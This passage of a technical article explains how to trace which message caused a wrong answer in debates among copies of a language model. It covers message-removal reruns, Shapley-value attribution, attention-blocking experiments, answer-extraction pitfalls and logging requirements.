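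Models trained on these runs learned to depend on that accident. They scored 99.7–100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost about four points. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current turn tied at 50.3% overall. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%) but worse on natural ones (20.0% to 54.5%). Results on natural failures are therefore the ones that matter when choosing a tool to debug real debates.

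Zheng and colleagues got more hopeful results by training simple classifiers on the internal numbers of small open models. The classifiers found more of the decisive steps than the models did when asked. With Qwen 1.5B, the classifier found 44.4% of the steps in the short logs, compared with 20.6% for the best prompt. They conclude that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. But the same problem complicates this finding, because the classifiers learned from labelled logs and the prompted models didn't, so some of the advantage may come from patterns in the labels.

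### Removing messages and running the debate again

The simplest way to test directly whether a message caused A's error is to remove it from A's input, have A answer again and check whether the error disappears. This works when a single message was responsible, but not when either of two messages could have caused the error on its own.

Suppose A has the right answer but will change it to 42, which is wrong, if at least one peer says 42. B and C both say it. If the program removes only B's message, A still reads 42 from C and changes its answer. The same happens if it removes only C's message, so each message gets zero blame. But removing both prevents the error, so together they must have caused it.

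Zhang and colleagues' definition has the same gap. If B and C answered separately, correcting one of their messages leaves the other in place, so neither is decisive for A's answer. The earliest step whose correction would give A the right answer is A's own revision, so the method would attribute the error to A, the copy that adopted its peers' answer.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, solves this. It credits each message with the change it makes to the result when the messages are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If B's message comes first, it causes the error and C's adds nothing; if C's comes first, the reverse is true. Each message therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of one half.

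In general, let v(S) be the chance that A makes the error when it reads only the messages in the set S. With n messages in all, the share of message i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of messages in S. For B's message, the empty set gives ½ × (1 − 0) and the set containing only C's message gives ½ × (1 − 1), which add up to ½. The shares always add up to the total effect of the messages, here 1.

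The shares alone don't say how to prevent the error. Suppose A needed to hear 42 from both peers before it changed its answer:

| | One peer is enough | Both peers are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A reads neither message | Right | Right |
| A reads only B's | Wrong | Right |
| A reads only C's | Wrong | Right |
| A reads both | Wrong | Wrong |
| Effect of removing one message | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each message | ½ | ½ |

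Correcting either message would have been enough in the right-hand case, but the left-hand case requires correcting both. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so it's worth also reporting the result for each combination of corrections.

Real copies also don't follow a fixed rule. Copy A might give the wrong answer, 42, in 10% of runs with neither message, 70% with either one and 80% with both. Removing one of the two messages then lowers the error rate by only 10 points. The Shapley value averages a message's effect when it is added first (60 points) and second (10 points), so it gives each message 35 points.

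The method takes many runs because it has to estimate those percentages. Estimating one to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 runs, so the four combinations of two messages need 400. In a debate among three copies with two revisions, six messages can influence a later answer: three from round 0 and three from round 1. Their 2⁶ = 64 combinations would take 6,400 runs. Twenty messages have over a million combinations, so the practical method is to sample random orders of the messages. Four hundred orders take at most 8,400 runs and estimate each share to within about 0.1. That many runs is practical for studying an important failure, but not for tracing every wrong answer.

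The result also depends on whether the program lets the other copies answer again after it removes a message. Suppose C said 42 only because it had read B's message in an earlier round. If the program removes B's message but keeps C's old text, A still reads 42, and the two messages share the blame equally. If C answers again without B's message, it no longer says 42, and the whole error traces back to B. Keeping C's text fixed measures what influenced A directly, while rerunning C shows where the error entered the debate.

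Deleting a message also shortens A's input and may leave A with no messages from peers. A more careful test replaces the message with neutral text of the same length. Replacing it with a corrected version instead tests whether the right answer would have prevented A's error.

### When and how a peer's message takes effect

Batra and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their three small models. In one, they checked whether a copy that changes its answer has already switched before it writes its reasons. They took replies in which a copy changed its answer, removed all its written reasoning and made it choose an option immediately after reading its input. They did the same for copies in the reflection control, which had changed their answers without seeing any peers.

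| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice matched the new answer, debate (%) | 65.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 |
| Immediate choice matched the new answer, reflection control (%) | 22.3 | 35.4 | 12.6 |
| Peers' influence removed by blocking attention (%) | 80 | 132 | 117 |

About half to two thirds of the changes in debate already showed in the copy's immediate choice, before it had written anything. Copies that kept their old answer nearly always chose it immediately too (97–99%), which suggests that writing out the reasons seldom brought a copy back after it had leaned towards a peer's answer. If C writes "I rechecked the multiplication and B is right", it may be explaining a choice it had already made, so the sentence is weak evidence of what changed its answer. But a third to a half of the changes appeared only later, so the written reasoning still mattered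 in many cases.

The effect on Qwen persisted when Batra and colleagues put neutral filler before the forced choice. When they inserted reasoning about a different question, the gap between debate and control shrank from 43 points to 5. Most of this narrowing came from a rise in the control, from 22% to 48%, which is hard to interpret.

They also split peers' messages into an answer and the reasoning for it. For Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied by 1.8 the odds that a copy chose its peers' option over its own. Seeing only the reasoning multiplied the odds by 3.7, and seeing the full messages by 7.0. In log-odds, reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects, and the Shapley value gives almost the same share. Reasoning's share was 60% for Gemma, but for both Gemma and Llama the separate effects didn't add up to the effect of the full message, so a percentage describes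 their results less well.

These shares probably overstate the importance of the argument itself, because Batra and colleagues removed only the line with the final answer, and working that ends in 12 + 315 − 81 still reveals it. Hao and colleagues' trial with GPT-4o, described earlier, suggests that the argument matters less, since peers' options alone produced about three quarters of the extra changes of answer. But that trial counted written answers and never showed the reasoning without the options, so the two results don't directly conflict.

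Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. For the last row of the table, Batra and colleagues blocked it between the disagreeing peers' messages and everything after them. In Llama and Gemma, this removed all the peers' influence. Figures above 100% mean that the copy leaned towards its peers even less than when filler replaced their messages. In Qwen, a fifth of the influence remained, because 24 of its 32 layers carry information forward in a running state that blocking attention doesn't affect.

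Blocking attention only at the point where a copy gives its answer removed less than half of the influence. Most of it had already passed into the text between the peers' messages and the answer, so checking only what the model attended to as it answered would miss it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models. It also blocked all the disagreeing peers at once, so it can't separate B's influence from C's.

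### Quoted answers and messages without words

A program that extracts answers from a debate can attribute an error to the wrong copy. Suppose copy C writes, "Agent A's answer is 236, but 15 × 21 is 315, so the answer is 246." A program that takes the first answer it finds would record 236 as C's answer. The log then appears to show C adopting A's mistake in the message that corrects it, and the vote count may change too.

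Ferreira and colleagues note in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that agents in debates routinely quote one another before they conclude, so a program that records the first answer it finds in a reply credits agents with answers they only quoted. For multiple-choice questions, Ferreira's team records the last explicit answer instead. They don't say how often recording the first answer goes wrong. Recording the last one could also fail if C wrote its conclusion first and mentioned A's 236 afterwards. Requiring every agent to put its answer in a separate field is safer, as long as the program also keeps the full reply so that someone can check a surprising change.

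Tracing a wrong answer is even harder when agents don't exchange words. A model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and some experimental systems pass these directly from one agent to another. Batra and colleagues inserted the vector behind one model's answer into a second model, in place of the first model's written message. The vector had at most about 11% of the text's effect. But with Llama and Qwen, a vector from a model that was wrong moved the receiver towards the wrong answer and away from the right one.

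Nobody can search a log of vectors for a wrong answer such as 305, but reruns can still trace it if the program saved each vector and where it was inserted. Batra and colleagues' controls show how to run them. A scrambled vector, a random vector of the same size and a vector from a different debate all had no effect, so whatever influence the original vector had came from its content.

### What a log has to contain

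Chen and colleagues record each agent's full input and output, tool calls and instructions, and keep a working copy of the system. Tracing an error in a debate among copies also requires the identifiers and lists of messages described earlier. The program should save each input exactly as the copy received it, after any shortening or reordering. It should also store the model version and the sampling settings, because a rerun on a different version tests a different system.

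How much of this someone needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| B's message could have influenced A directly | A's complete input, with an identifier for each message in it |
| A changed its answer after reading its peers | A's full replies before and after, and the answer the program took from each |
| Reading its peers made A more likely to change | Repeated reruns of A's turn with and without their messages |
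| B's message contributed a certain share | Reruns with the different combinations of messages |
| B's message made the group's wrong answer more likely | Reruns of the rest of the debate, including the final vote |

The log alone can rule out a message as the cause of an error, but it can't prove that a message caused it. Rerunning the debate with and without the message shows how much the message changes the chance of the error, but not whether it caused the error in the original run. Suppose A gives the wrong answer, 236, in 80 of 100 reruns with B's message and in 30 of 100 without it. The message clearly makes the error more likely. If it never prevents the error, A would have given 30 of those 80 wrong answers anyway, so only 50 depend on the message. We can therefore say only that B's message probably caused the error in the logged debate, with a chance of about five in eight.
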